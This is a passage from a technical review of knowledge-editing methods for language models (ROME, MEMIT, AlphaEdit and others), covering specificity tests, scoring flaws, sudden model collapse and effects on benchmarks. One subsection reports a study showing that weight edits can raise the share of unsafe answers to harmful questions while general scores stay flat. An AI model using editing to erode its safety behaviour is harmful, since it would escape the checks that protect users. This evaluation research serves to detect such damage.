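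Thibodeau tested whether ROME changes a concept or a word by editing the source of cheese from cow's milk to cow dung. The edit didn't change what the model wrote about "fromage", the French word for cheese. But edits to "cheese", "cheddar", "feta" and similar words each lowered the probability of "milk" for all the other words in the group, and the edit to "cheddar" lowered it more for "cheese" than for "cheddar". Whether "dung" became more likely than "milk" for the other cheeses depended on the prompt. If the edits had followed meaning, they would have carried over from cheese to fromage and would not have spread from feta to gouda. The results better fit the leakage formula, in which a word's share of the change depends on its key, not its meaning, although Thibodeau did not measure the keys.

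The Louvre and Obama example came from an interpretability hackathon that Apart Research held the same year. In the version that Thibodeau quotes, the prompt was "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", and the edited model continued with "Rome". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, whose study grew out of the hackathon, call such failures "loud facts". They noticed that the edit also raised the highest logit considerably, so it had done more than replace "Paris" with "Rome". Thibodeau had a similar impression from GPT-2, whose output mentioned Rome much more often after the edit than it had mentioned Paris before. The pattern was less clear when the new location was somewhere other than Rome.

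Like the Louvre example, Thibodeau's prompts were hand-picked, so they give no failure rate.

### CounterFact+ and its three measures

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues turned the hackathon example into a systematic test, CounterFact+, by putting a statement of the edit before every neighbourhood prompt. In the Darrieux record, the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" comes before "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French. They applied the test to single edits made with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new fact but limits how much any weight can change.

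They used three measures. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the neighbourhood prompts, $o^c$ the correct answer, $o^*$ the answer that the edit promotes, and $P^*$ the edited model's probabilities. The first is the Neighbourhood Score familiar from CounterFact, and the second, the Neighbourhood Magnitude, is the average gap between the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[P^*(o^c \mid x_i) > P^*(o^* \mid x_i)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{NM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(P^*(o^c \mid x_i) - P^*(o^* \mid x_i)\bigr).$$

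The third measure, Neighbourhood KL Divergence, is the average KL divergence over the same prompts.

The added sentence lowers the Neighbourhood Score even for an unedited model, from 0.83 to 0.63 in GPT-J. Subtracting the unedited model's drop from the edited model's drop gives the excess, the part that the sentence alone does not account for.

| Model | Edit | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Excess |
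|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium (355M) | none | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| | constrained fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| | ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | none | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | |
| | constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-J (6B) | none | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
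| | constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

ROME and MEMIT appear to hardly affect similar subjects on CounterFact, but on CounterFact+ the excess is between 0.19 and 0.36. The ranking also changes, from MEMIT as the most specific method on CounterFact in both models where it was an option to constrained fine-tuning on CounterFact+ in all three models. But fine-tuning's edits carry over less well to paraphrases, and a method that changes little tends to look specific, so this result doesn't make fine-tuning the better method.

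Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues see preliminary evidence that edits become more specific in larger models, but they warn that the unedited models also improve with size. The excess, which accounts for this improvement, shows no steady trend. For ROME, it rises from 0.32 to 0.36 and then falls to 0.26 as model size increases. For MEMIT, it rises slightly from GPT-2 XL to GPT-J.

The other two measures agree with the score. In GPT-J, ROME's Neighbourhood Magnitude falls from 0.05 to −0.12, so on CounterFact+ the edited model gives the edit's answer a higher probability on average than the correct one. The unedited model's magnitude rises from 0.07 to 0.11, although its score falls. Perhaps the extra sentence makes it clearer that a language (or a city, in other records) should come next, which would raise the probability of the right answer where the model is sure of it.

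In GPT-J, the KL divergence after a ROME edit is 0.0000035 on CounterFact and 0.000018 on CounterFact+, about five times as large. The ratio is about 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, the ratios are about 22 for ROME, 31 for MEMIT and 1.3 for constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT's ratios are higher than ROME's only because its divergence on CounterFact is much lower, and its divergence on CounterFact+ is still lower than ROME's.

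The absolute values are too small to be ordinary KL divergences. On CounterFact+, ROME changes GPT-J's average gap between the probabilities of the two answers by 0.23. Pinsker's inequality gives the smallest divergence compatible with a given shift in probability, which here is an average of 0.026, more than a thousand times the published figure. The code probably averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, when the definition requires a sum. That would scale every value by the same factor, so the ratios would not change.

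### Whether the added sentence misleads the model

One objection to CounterFact+ is that it tricks the model, because the added sentence is false and puts the wrong answer into the prompt just before the question. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the unedited model's drop comes from recency bias, a tendency of language models to repeat what they have just read. Subtracting that drop is a reasonable correction, but it assumes that the effects of the bias and the edit simply add together, which may not be true. If the sentence leaves "French" and "English" almost equally probable, even a small side effect of the edit is enough to change which one is more likely.

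This objection applies less to the KL ratios, because the edited and unedited models were given the same sentence before the comparison. But the most direct answer is a test without a false sentence. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited 1,683 facts one at a time and then asked about other properties of the same subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is". Such prompts name the subject but contain neither a false statement nor the new answer, so the model cannot copy that answer from the prompt. They also repeated the CounterFact+ test on newer and larger models. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer was more probable than the one introduced by the edit.

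| Model | Edit | Neighbourhood prompts | Same prompts after the edit statement | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | none | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| | ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| | MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | none | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| | ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| | MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | none | 80.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
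| | ROME | 72.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| | MEMIT | 77.5 | 16.2 | 35.2 |

The GPT-J figures closely match those from 2023. The results in the last column largely rule out the objection, because naming the subject alone causes failures in all three models. These failures are more frequent than after a false sentence in GPT-J and Llama 3, but less frequent in GPT-NeoX. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the edit's answer an average probability of 48.4% on questions about other facts, and the correct answer 3.3%. The larger models are no safer as a group. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, has the lowest scores after the edit statement. Llama 3 still scores fairly well after the statement when edited with ROME, but not when edited with MEMIT, so the result depends on the combination of method and model.

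Wang and colleagues also tested whether attention carries the new value to places where it does not belong. They ran the edited GPT-J on prompts from both tests but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. This lowered the probability of the edit's answer by 54.0% on one kind of prompt and by 89.6% on the other. They then added a penalty to ROME that discourages attention heads from focusing on the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. In GPT-J, the penalty raised the score on prompts that follow the edit statement from 30.4% to 49.4%, and the score on other facts from 11.9% to 27.8%, but lowered the score on paraphrases by about three points. It recovered well over half of the loss on the first test but less than a quarter of the loss on the second, so excessive attention to the subject is probably an important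 cause but not the only one.

### Scores that barely move

CounterFact+ changes the prompts, whereas *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how researchers score the answers. It points out that specificity tests compare the edited model with an answer key, although their purpose is to find out whether the model has changed. The key is a poor record of what the model said before the edit, because the model may never have known the answer or may give it in a different form, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Teacher forcing adds another problem, because once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", the model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

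To find out how much this matters, they asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions and had a second language model compare its responses with the answer key. Only 33% of the responses agreed with the key, and of those, only 0.5% matched it token for token. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on the questions where the response agreed with the key and 37.6% on the rest. Because teacher-forced accuracy is nearly the same whether or not the model knows the answer, it is unlikely to show when an edit has made the model forget.

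They then varied how strongly MEMIT protects old knowledge. MEMIT chooses the correction $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i}\|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j}\|\Delta k_j\|^2,$$

where $k_i$ are the keys of the edited facts, $m_i$ the outputs they should produce, and $k_j$ a sample of other keys. A small $\lambda$ gives weak protection. For each value of $\lambda$, they made 2,000 edits to the model at once and measured specificity on a version of CounterFact. Besides an answer-based score and the KL divergence, they used top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ most probable next tokens that are the same before and after editing. With $k = 1$, this is the percentage of prompts on which the most probable token has not changed.

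| $\lambda$ | Neighbourhood score (%) | KL divergence | Same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting, the neighbourhood score is 1.6 points below the unedited model's, but the most probable token changed on 23% of the prompts. On zsRE, the same setting raised teacher-forced accuracy on unrelated facts from 38.5% to 43.4%, but the most probable token changed on 56.4% of prompts. Accuracy may have risen because the 2,000 zsRE-style edits taught the model to answer in that style.

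If so, some of the change that the new measures detect is a change of style rather than damage. Liu and colleagues validate a measure by how closely it follows $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ sets a penalty on change, so any measure of change is bound to follow it. This test shows that the new measures are sensitive to change, but it doesn't show that they detect harm. Both measures also use only the first token after the question, so they would miss an answer that goes wrong later.

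The new measures ranked ten editing methods more consistently across the two datasets than the answer-based measures did. The Kendall correlation between the two datasets' rankings (1 means the same order and 0 no relation) was 0.97 for top-token agreement and 0.75 for KL divergence. It was 0.28 for one answer-based measure and −0.09 for the other, though the −0.09 compares neighbourhood scores on one dataset with teacher-forced accuracy on the other. The rankings are best read alongside the edits' success rates. On CounterFact, WISE kept the top token on 97.7% of prompts, the best result of the ten, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

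The new scoring uses the same prompts as before, so an edited model that continues a sentence about the Louvre and Obama with "Rome" would still pass the test.

### Noise in place of new prompts

Writing prompts for every way in which an edit might spread is impossible, so Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, generate test inputs that are not text at all. They are a different team from the one behind the critique of scoring. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, takes the embeddings $E$ of a CounterFact prompt (its token vectors before the first layer) and adds random noise to the tokens of the subject, to those of the relation, or to all of them:

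$$\tilde{E} = E + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \quad \sigma = 0.3.$$

Making three noisy versions of each of 2,000 prompts gives 6,000 test inputs without human labelling. Because these inputs have no correct answer, the benchmark compares the edited and unedited models by the cosine similarity of their hidden states at the last token. Embedding stability is the average similarity on the noisy inputs, and text stability is the average on 5,000 ordinary CounterFact prompts about other subjects, such as "George Orwell spoke the language". An unedited model scores 100 on both.

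After 1,000 rounds of editing, the scores were as follows:

| Model | Method | Specificity on CounterFact (unedited model) | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 67.6 (78.7) | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| | AlphaEdit | 70.1 (78.7) | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | MEMIT | 70.1 (90.0) | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 77.2 (90.0) | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 70.8 (83.9) | 83.7 | 75.7 |
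| | AlphaEdit | 78.6 (83.9) | 87.1 | 83.4 |

*Beyond Local Edits* contrasts AlphaEdit's 99.6% success rate in GPT-2 XL with its embedding stability of 67.7 and concludes that the usual benchmarks may overestimate how robust edits are. But the success rate measures only whether the edit worked. Specificity is the fairer comparison, and it had already fallen by almost nine points. Embedding stability is also a cosine, not a percentage of preserved answers, so 67.7 does not mean that the model has lost a third of them. The Llama 3 result is more useful, because AlphaEdit is seven points more specific than MEMIT on CounterFact's prompts but practically equal to it on the noisy inputs. AlphaEdit's advantage in Llama 3 may be confined to the sort of prompt on which researchers usually test it.

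The noisy inputs are hard to interpret because they need not correspond to any text, and a large change at an input no user can produce does no harm. In a model with 4,096 coordinates per token, noise of this strength adds a vector with a length of about 19 to each affected embedding. Whether that is a small or large change depends on the length of the model's own embeddings, which differs between models. Since all the noise is added to prompts about edited facts, the method tests more inputs near those prompts but doesn't test, for instance, whether an edit has affected the model's answers about chemistry.

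Some indirect evidence suggests that the noisy inputs are relevant to real text. Liu, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to AlphaEdit for changing the model's predictions on noisy versions of the edited prompt. Specificity on ordinary neighbourhood prompts then rose by about two points in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and by almost three in Llama 3. Protecting predictions on the noisy inputs would not have helped with these prompts if the two had nothing in common.

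### Edits that hold only in the format of the test

Harder tests have also shown that many edits do not work as well as reported. This is a problem of efficacy, meaning whether the edit makes the intended change, rather than a side effect on other answers. The cause is similar, though, because the original tests resembled the conditions under which researchers made the edits.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 96.8% under the usual test procedure, similar to the rates in earlier papers. The average fell to 38.5% when the same edited models had to answer as they would for a user. The ranking of the methods also changed. WISE, which stores edits in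 a separate memory, fell from 99.8% to 21.6%, and ROME from 95.5% to 58.5%.

The two procedures differ in four ways, which Yang and colleagues measured on 3,000 of the questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| A short instruction comes before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
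| The model continues from its own tokens, not the correct ones | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The answer ends where the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most serious of the flaws because it gives the model both the content and the length of the answer. The table shows these effects separately, and length matters more for all four methods. Models often produced the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another said that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that cuts the output off after the right number of tokens hides these errors. Unedited models can also continue past an answer, so editing may not have caused all of the drop in performance.

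*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the editing procedure the same but negates the test question. It comes from much the same team as the critique of specificity scores. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the model has to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and the test counts how often it still answers "English". Nine methods each made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With MEMIT, the new answer appeared in 98.2% of cases on the ordinary CounterFact question and in 69.4% on the negated one. On zsRE the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. In the reverse experiment, after edits of the form "is not English", the model answered the ordinary CounterFact question with "English" 81.5% of the time.

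The paper concludes that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but its figures are less uniform. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, MEMIT's edits produced the new answer for 77.5% of ordinary questions and only 6.2% of negated ones. The main results also lack a baseline from the unedited model. Even before the edit, a model could correctly complete a sentence about what Darrieux's mother tongue is not with "English", so some of these answers may have nothing to do with the edit.

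In a second test, the edited models had to classify a statement of the new fact as true or false. MEMIT's CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 93.4% of the time on the usual question, but the model classified the new statement as true in only 37.3% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The way these methods work partly explains both results. They change the layer's output at the last token of the subject's name, and a transformer processes "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not". The edited layer therefore adds the same vector in both cases, and only later layers can take account of the negation. The edit doesn't train them to do so, because the search for the new value rewards only the word "English" after a statement about Darrieux's mother tongue. The edit may therefore be closer to a link between a name and a word than to a new belief about a language. Such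 a link would also produce "New York" as the color of the Eiffel Tower. It would pass a test that uses the wording of the edit, and it would also pass on the neighbourhood prompts, because none of them contains the subject's name.

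## Edited models on general tests, after one edit and after many

Neighbourhood prompts, even the harder ones, test only factual recall. Researchers use general benchmarks to test other abilities users may want an edited model to have, such as solving arithmetic problems or judging whether a review is favourable. In early 2024, they found that editing can destroy these abilities, either gradually over hundreds of edits or at once with a single edit.

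### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, applying each new edit to the already edited model. They drew four random samples of 1,000 records from CounterFact and never edited the same subject twice. About every ten edits, they tested the model on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding: judging the sentiment of a review, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling whether a sentence is grammatical.

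The decline had two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily, the GLUE scores slipped and the model lost a growing share of its earlier edits. This loss is a side effect too, since the earlier edits concerned different subjects. Then, after 100 edits in some samples and closer to 1,000 in others, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all its earlier edits and fail all four tasks, and further edits no longer worked. Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit.

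GPT-J lasted longer with MEMIT than with ROME. It collapsed after about 1,400 MEMIT edits, and until then it forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. Its GLUE scores held up, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed. Each task had only 200 examples, which is enough to detect a collapse but not to measure small declines reliably, because accuracy on a sample of that size has a margin of error of up to seven points.

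Gupta and colleagues tested whether disabling edits were harmful by themselves or only after many others, by making the same edits in a fresh model. With ROME, these edits still disabled the model, and they moved the edited weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. With MEMIT, the edit that had disabled the model at the end of a series did not do so when it was made first. ROME therefore seemed to have two separate problems, a slow accumulation of damage and certain facts that it could not edit safely.

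### How the choice of dataset hid the collapse

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found the sudden collapse independently. After one ROME edit to tell GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text. Running benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they searched for more such cases with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

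$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues computed perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted any value above 1,000 as a collapse. Single ROME edits from CounterFact caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For two of these models, the table compares the worst case with the unedited model. PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical situations. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible ending of a passage, and in LAMBADA it predicts a passage's last word.

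| Model | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0 | |
| GPT-J, unedited | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 | 50 |
| GPT-J, one edit | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0 | 184,391 |
| Llama 2, unedited | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 37 |
| Llama 2, one edit | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 7,751 |

The same search with edits from zsRE found no collapse. Gupta and colleagues later confirmed this difference between the datasets in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They suspected that the cause was the kind of fact, the style of the prompts or CounterFact's one-word answers. A team that took its edits only from zsRE would have concluded that ROME never destroys a model. Better test questions would not have corrected this, because the team would not have made the edits that trigger the failure.

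Gupta and colleagues avoided zsRE in their first study because its edits are written as questions, and about 70% of the successful edits failed when the prompt was a sentence to complete. For example, after they changed Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, the model still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

Testing on CounterFact could also miss the collapses, because they came from only 107 distinct records, about half a percent of the dataset. If 85 of its 21,919 records disable GPT-J, a random sample of 100 edits has a 68% chance of containing none of them, and those records would barely change an average over thousands of edits.

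The usual specificity test, locality, could also miss a collapse. Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it named Microsoft as the maker of Motion, an Apple product. Perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy fell from 70.8% to 54.6%, but the edit scored a perfect 1 on locality. Another edit, which changed the model's location for Vanderbilt University to Toronto, left perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged but scored 0 on locality.

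### An irregularity in the code

The cause was the mismatch in ROME's code that Gupta and colleagues described in *Rebuilding ROME*. With $k_*$ for the averaged key and $k_\circ$ for the key from the prompt alone, the code's correction was

$$\Delta W = (v_* - Wk_\circ)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_\circ}.$$

Multiplying this by $k_\circ$ gives exactly $v_* - Wk_\circ$, the change that the edit needs, however small the denominator is. The edit therefore works on its own prompt, and a success score gives no warning. Any other key $k$ receives the same change multiplied by

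$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_\circ}.$$

Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $k_* = (1,1)$ and $k_\circ = (1,-0.9)$. The denominator is then 0.1, so an unrelated key $(1,0)$ receives ten times the change intended for the subject. If $k_*$ were used in every position, the unrelated key would receive half the intended change.

This may explain a pattern that Yang and colleagues noticed. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subjects of the harmful edits were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". When the model reads such a prompt alone, nothing precedes the subject, but the averaged key comes mostly from versions with text in front. The key from the prompt alone could therefore differ a great deal from the averaged key. In Llama 2, the subjects of the harmful edits were mostly names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.",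 and it is less obvious why their keys should differ.

Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs, each of which uses one key throughout. r-ROME uses the averaged key, as the published method intended, and p-ROME uses the prompt-only key. Both prevented the sudden collapse, so the cause was the mismatch between the keys, not either key alone. The table gives percentages for GPT-J after 5,000 edits in a row and, for comparison, after separate edits.

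| Version | Edit | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, in a row | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| p-ROME, in a row | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |
| r-ROME, in a row | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |

The repair, r-ROME, did not stop the slow decline. Its neighbourhood score was 21 points lower after 5,000 edits in a row than after separate edits. The paper says in its main text that r-ROME allows long series of edits without loss of performance, but its limitations section says that performance on other tasks still declines at scale.

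Disabling edits were thus a side effect of one implementation of ROME, while the gradual loss seems to come from the method itself. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes by testing the finished model, so a study of side effects needs to state both the method and the code it used.

### Two studies that disagree

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used broader benchmarks and more editors. Besides ROME and MEMIT, it tested PMET, a close relative of MEMIT; MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes; GRACE, which stores edits in additional parameters; and KN, which changes individual neurons. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU after a series of CounterFact edits.

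| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND | GRACE | KN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 24.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | not tested | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 0 | 0 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Scores near zero mean the model no longer produced usable answers. After 10,000 edits, the models that Li and colleagues tested returned only empty or random text.

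They conclude that editing affects all abilities about equally, but their results include exceptions. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost 1.6 points on MMLU but almost a third of its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems (from 14.4% to 9.9%). An editor's effect on one model is also a poor guide to its effect on another. PMET hardly affected Llama 2's scores after 1,000 edits, but it reduced Mistral 7B's scores to zero after 20.

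Yang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Li and colleagues' and got nearly opposite results. They made 107 edits in a row to the same Llama 2 model, leaving out the records that had caused collapses. ROME did almost no harm (PIQA accuracy fell from 78.5% to 78.0%), while MEND destroyed the model's performance. In Li and colleagues' study, ROME destroyed performance within 100 edits and MEND did no harm in 1,000. Both teams took their edits from CounterFact and used the EasyEdit software library.

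The omitted records probably don't explain the difference for ROME. Only 21 of them disable Llama 2, so 100 random edits would include at least one about 9% of the time. Different settings or software versions seem more likely explanations. So does the choice of edits, since Li and colleagues used one fixed sample. Until someone resolves the conflict, neither table reliably shows how many edits a method can safely make.

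The experiment by Yang and colleagues also shows that perplexity, used as a quick check for collapse, can miss the loss of a particular ability. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama 2's perplexity was about 100, far below the collapse threshold of 1,000. Yet its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%.

Li and colleagues also report, based on the Pythia family, that larger models suffer fewer side effects, but their figures for ROME don't support this. After ten edits, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% on MMLU, while a model with about a billion parameters still scored 25.5%. All the Pythia models score close to 25% before editing, so MMLU can show only whether they still answer, not whether they have forgotten anything.

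### What newer editors have tested

There is evidence that several editors from 2025 and 2026 protect general ability, but how widely it applies depends on the number of edits and the choice of benchmarks. One of these editors, AlphaEdit, projects its corrections away from a set of protected keys. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), 100 medical edits with AlphaEdit lowered a model's HellaSwag accuracy from 79.2% to 78.5%, whereas MEMIT lowered it to 25.9%, about the level of guessing.

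AlphaEdit did less well with thousands of edits. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports substantial losses on arithmetic, sentiment and inference when AlphaEdit or MEMIT changed thousands of facts at once. The paper's own editor kept nearly all of the model's original performance on these tests after 10,000 edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores were competitive at first but dropped later. They held up better with RLSEdit, the paper's own editor. This paper used a wider set of tests than the first, with five GLUE tasks, MMLU, GSM8K and two programming benchmarks.

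*EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its mean score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. It also gives the results for each task, which matter because a mean can hide a large loss on one of them. The largest loss was on MRPC, the paraphrase test that GPT-2 XL had failed early in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

On other tests, scores drop after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured instruction following in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after editing the model with the paper's own method. The overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

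The damage also depends on how the edits are made. *MEMOIR* (2025) attributes much of it to repeated changes to the same matrix, which gradually overwrite earlier ones. It stores edits in a separate memory, uses them only for prompts that resemble an edited one, and extends the series to 15,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that 10,000 edits still worked in Llama 3 8B when it made them as a batch, but not one after another. Batch editing also preserved general ability better. This is hard to reconcile with the losses from simultaneous edits in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, although that study edited different models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

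### A steady score alongside a change in safety

None of the benchmarks named so far tests whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, show that an edit can affect these refusals while barely changing a general score. After an edit to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, MMLU accuracy went from 46.86% to 46.82%. On a set of harmful questions, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe rose from 3.7% to 7.9%.

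These shares correspond to about 7 and 15 answers out of 190. Nine answers became unsafe and one became safe, a split that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The result shows that a stable MMLU score is not evidence that a model's safety is unchanged. It doesn't show what an ordinary factual edit would do, because the edits in this study were meant to probe safety.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap with ordinary CounterFact edits. After 100 MEMIT edits to the same chat model, MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of its original value, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell from 30.2% to 24.7%.

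Safety benchmark scores can also be misleading. On ToxiGen, where a model classifies statements as hateful or harmless, the unedited Llama 2 scored 42.8%. After KN had reduced its MMLU score to zero, it scored 43.3% at some points in the series of edits and 56.7% at others. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the broken model gave every statement the same label at each point but switched labels between points. The rise to 56.7% is therefore not evidence that the model became safer.

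### Answers that go wrong after the first word

Even after a single edit, a model can get a high locality score for a wrong answer, because the usual score depends on the first token of the answer. Gu and colleagues edited a model to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams, then asked whether Steph Curry had ever changed teams. The unedited model said that the Golden State Warriors were Curry's only team. The edited model also began with "The Golden State Warriors" but went on to credit Curry with a championship in Toronto, and its locality score was still 1.0.

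To detect such problems, Gu and colleagues measure how much a model's answers vary. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Another language model rewrites a question in six ways, from a change of one word to an elaborate metaphor.
2. The tested model answers each version five times.
3. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. The average distance of the answers from the centre of their own group of five gives the aleatoric uncertainty, the variation when the wording stays the same.
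5. The average distance between the centres of the six groups gives the epistemic uncertainty, the variation caused by rewording.

The total uncertainty $U$ is the mean of the two, and the result is its relative growth after the edit:

$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}.$$

They first compared this measure with human judgement on 20 edits. Two annotators rated answers to the edited question and to two related ones on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows the ratings averaged over the three kinds of question.

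| Editor | Edit success | Locality | Rating before | Rating after | Growth in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96.6% | 96.2% | 3.75 | 3.32 | 35% |
| MEMIT | 91.6% | 81.6% | 3.77 | 3.08 | 43% |
| ROME | 91.6% | 84.1% | 2.78 | 2.18 | 54% |

The ratings fell for all three editors, even AlphaEdit, which had nearly perfect scores. But the agreement with the uncertainty measure is weak evidence, because MEMIT's rating fell more than ROME's even though ROME's uncertainty grew more. ROME's rating before editing is also about a point lower than the others, which is odd if all three started from the same model and questions.

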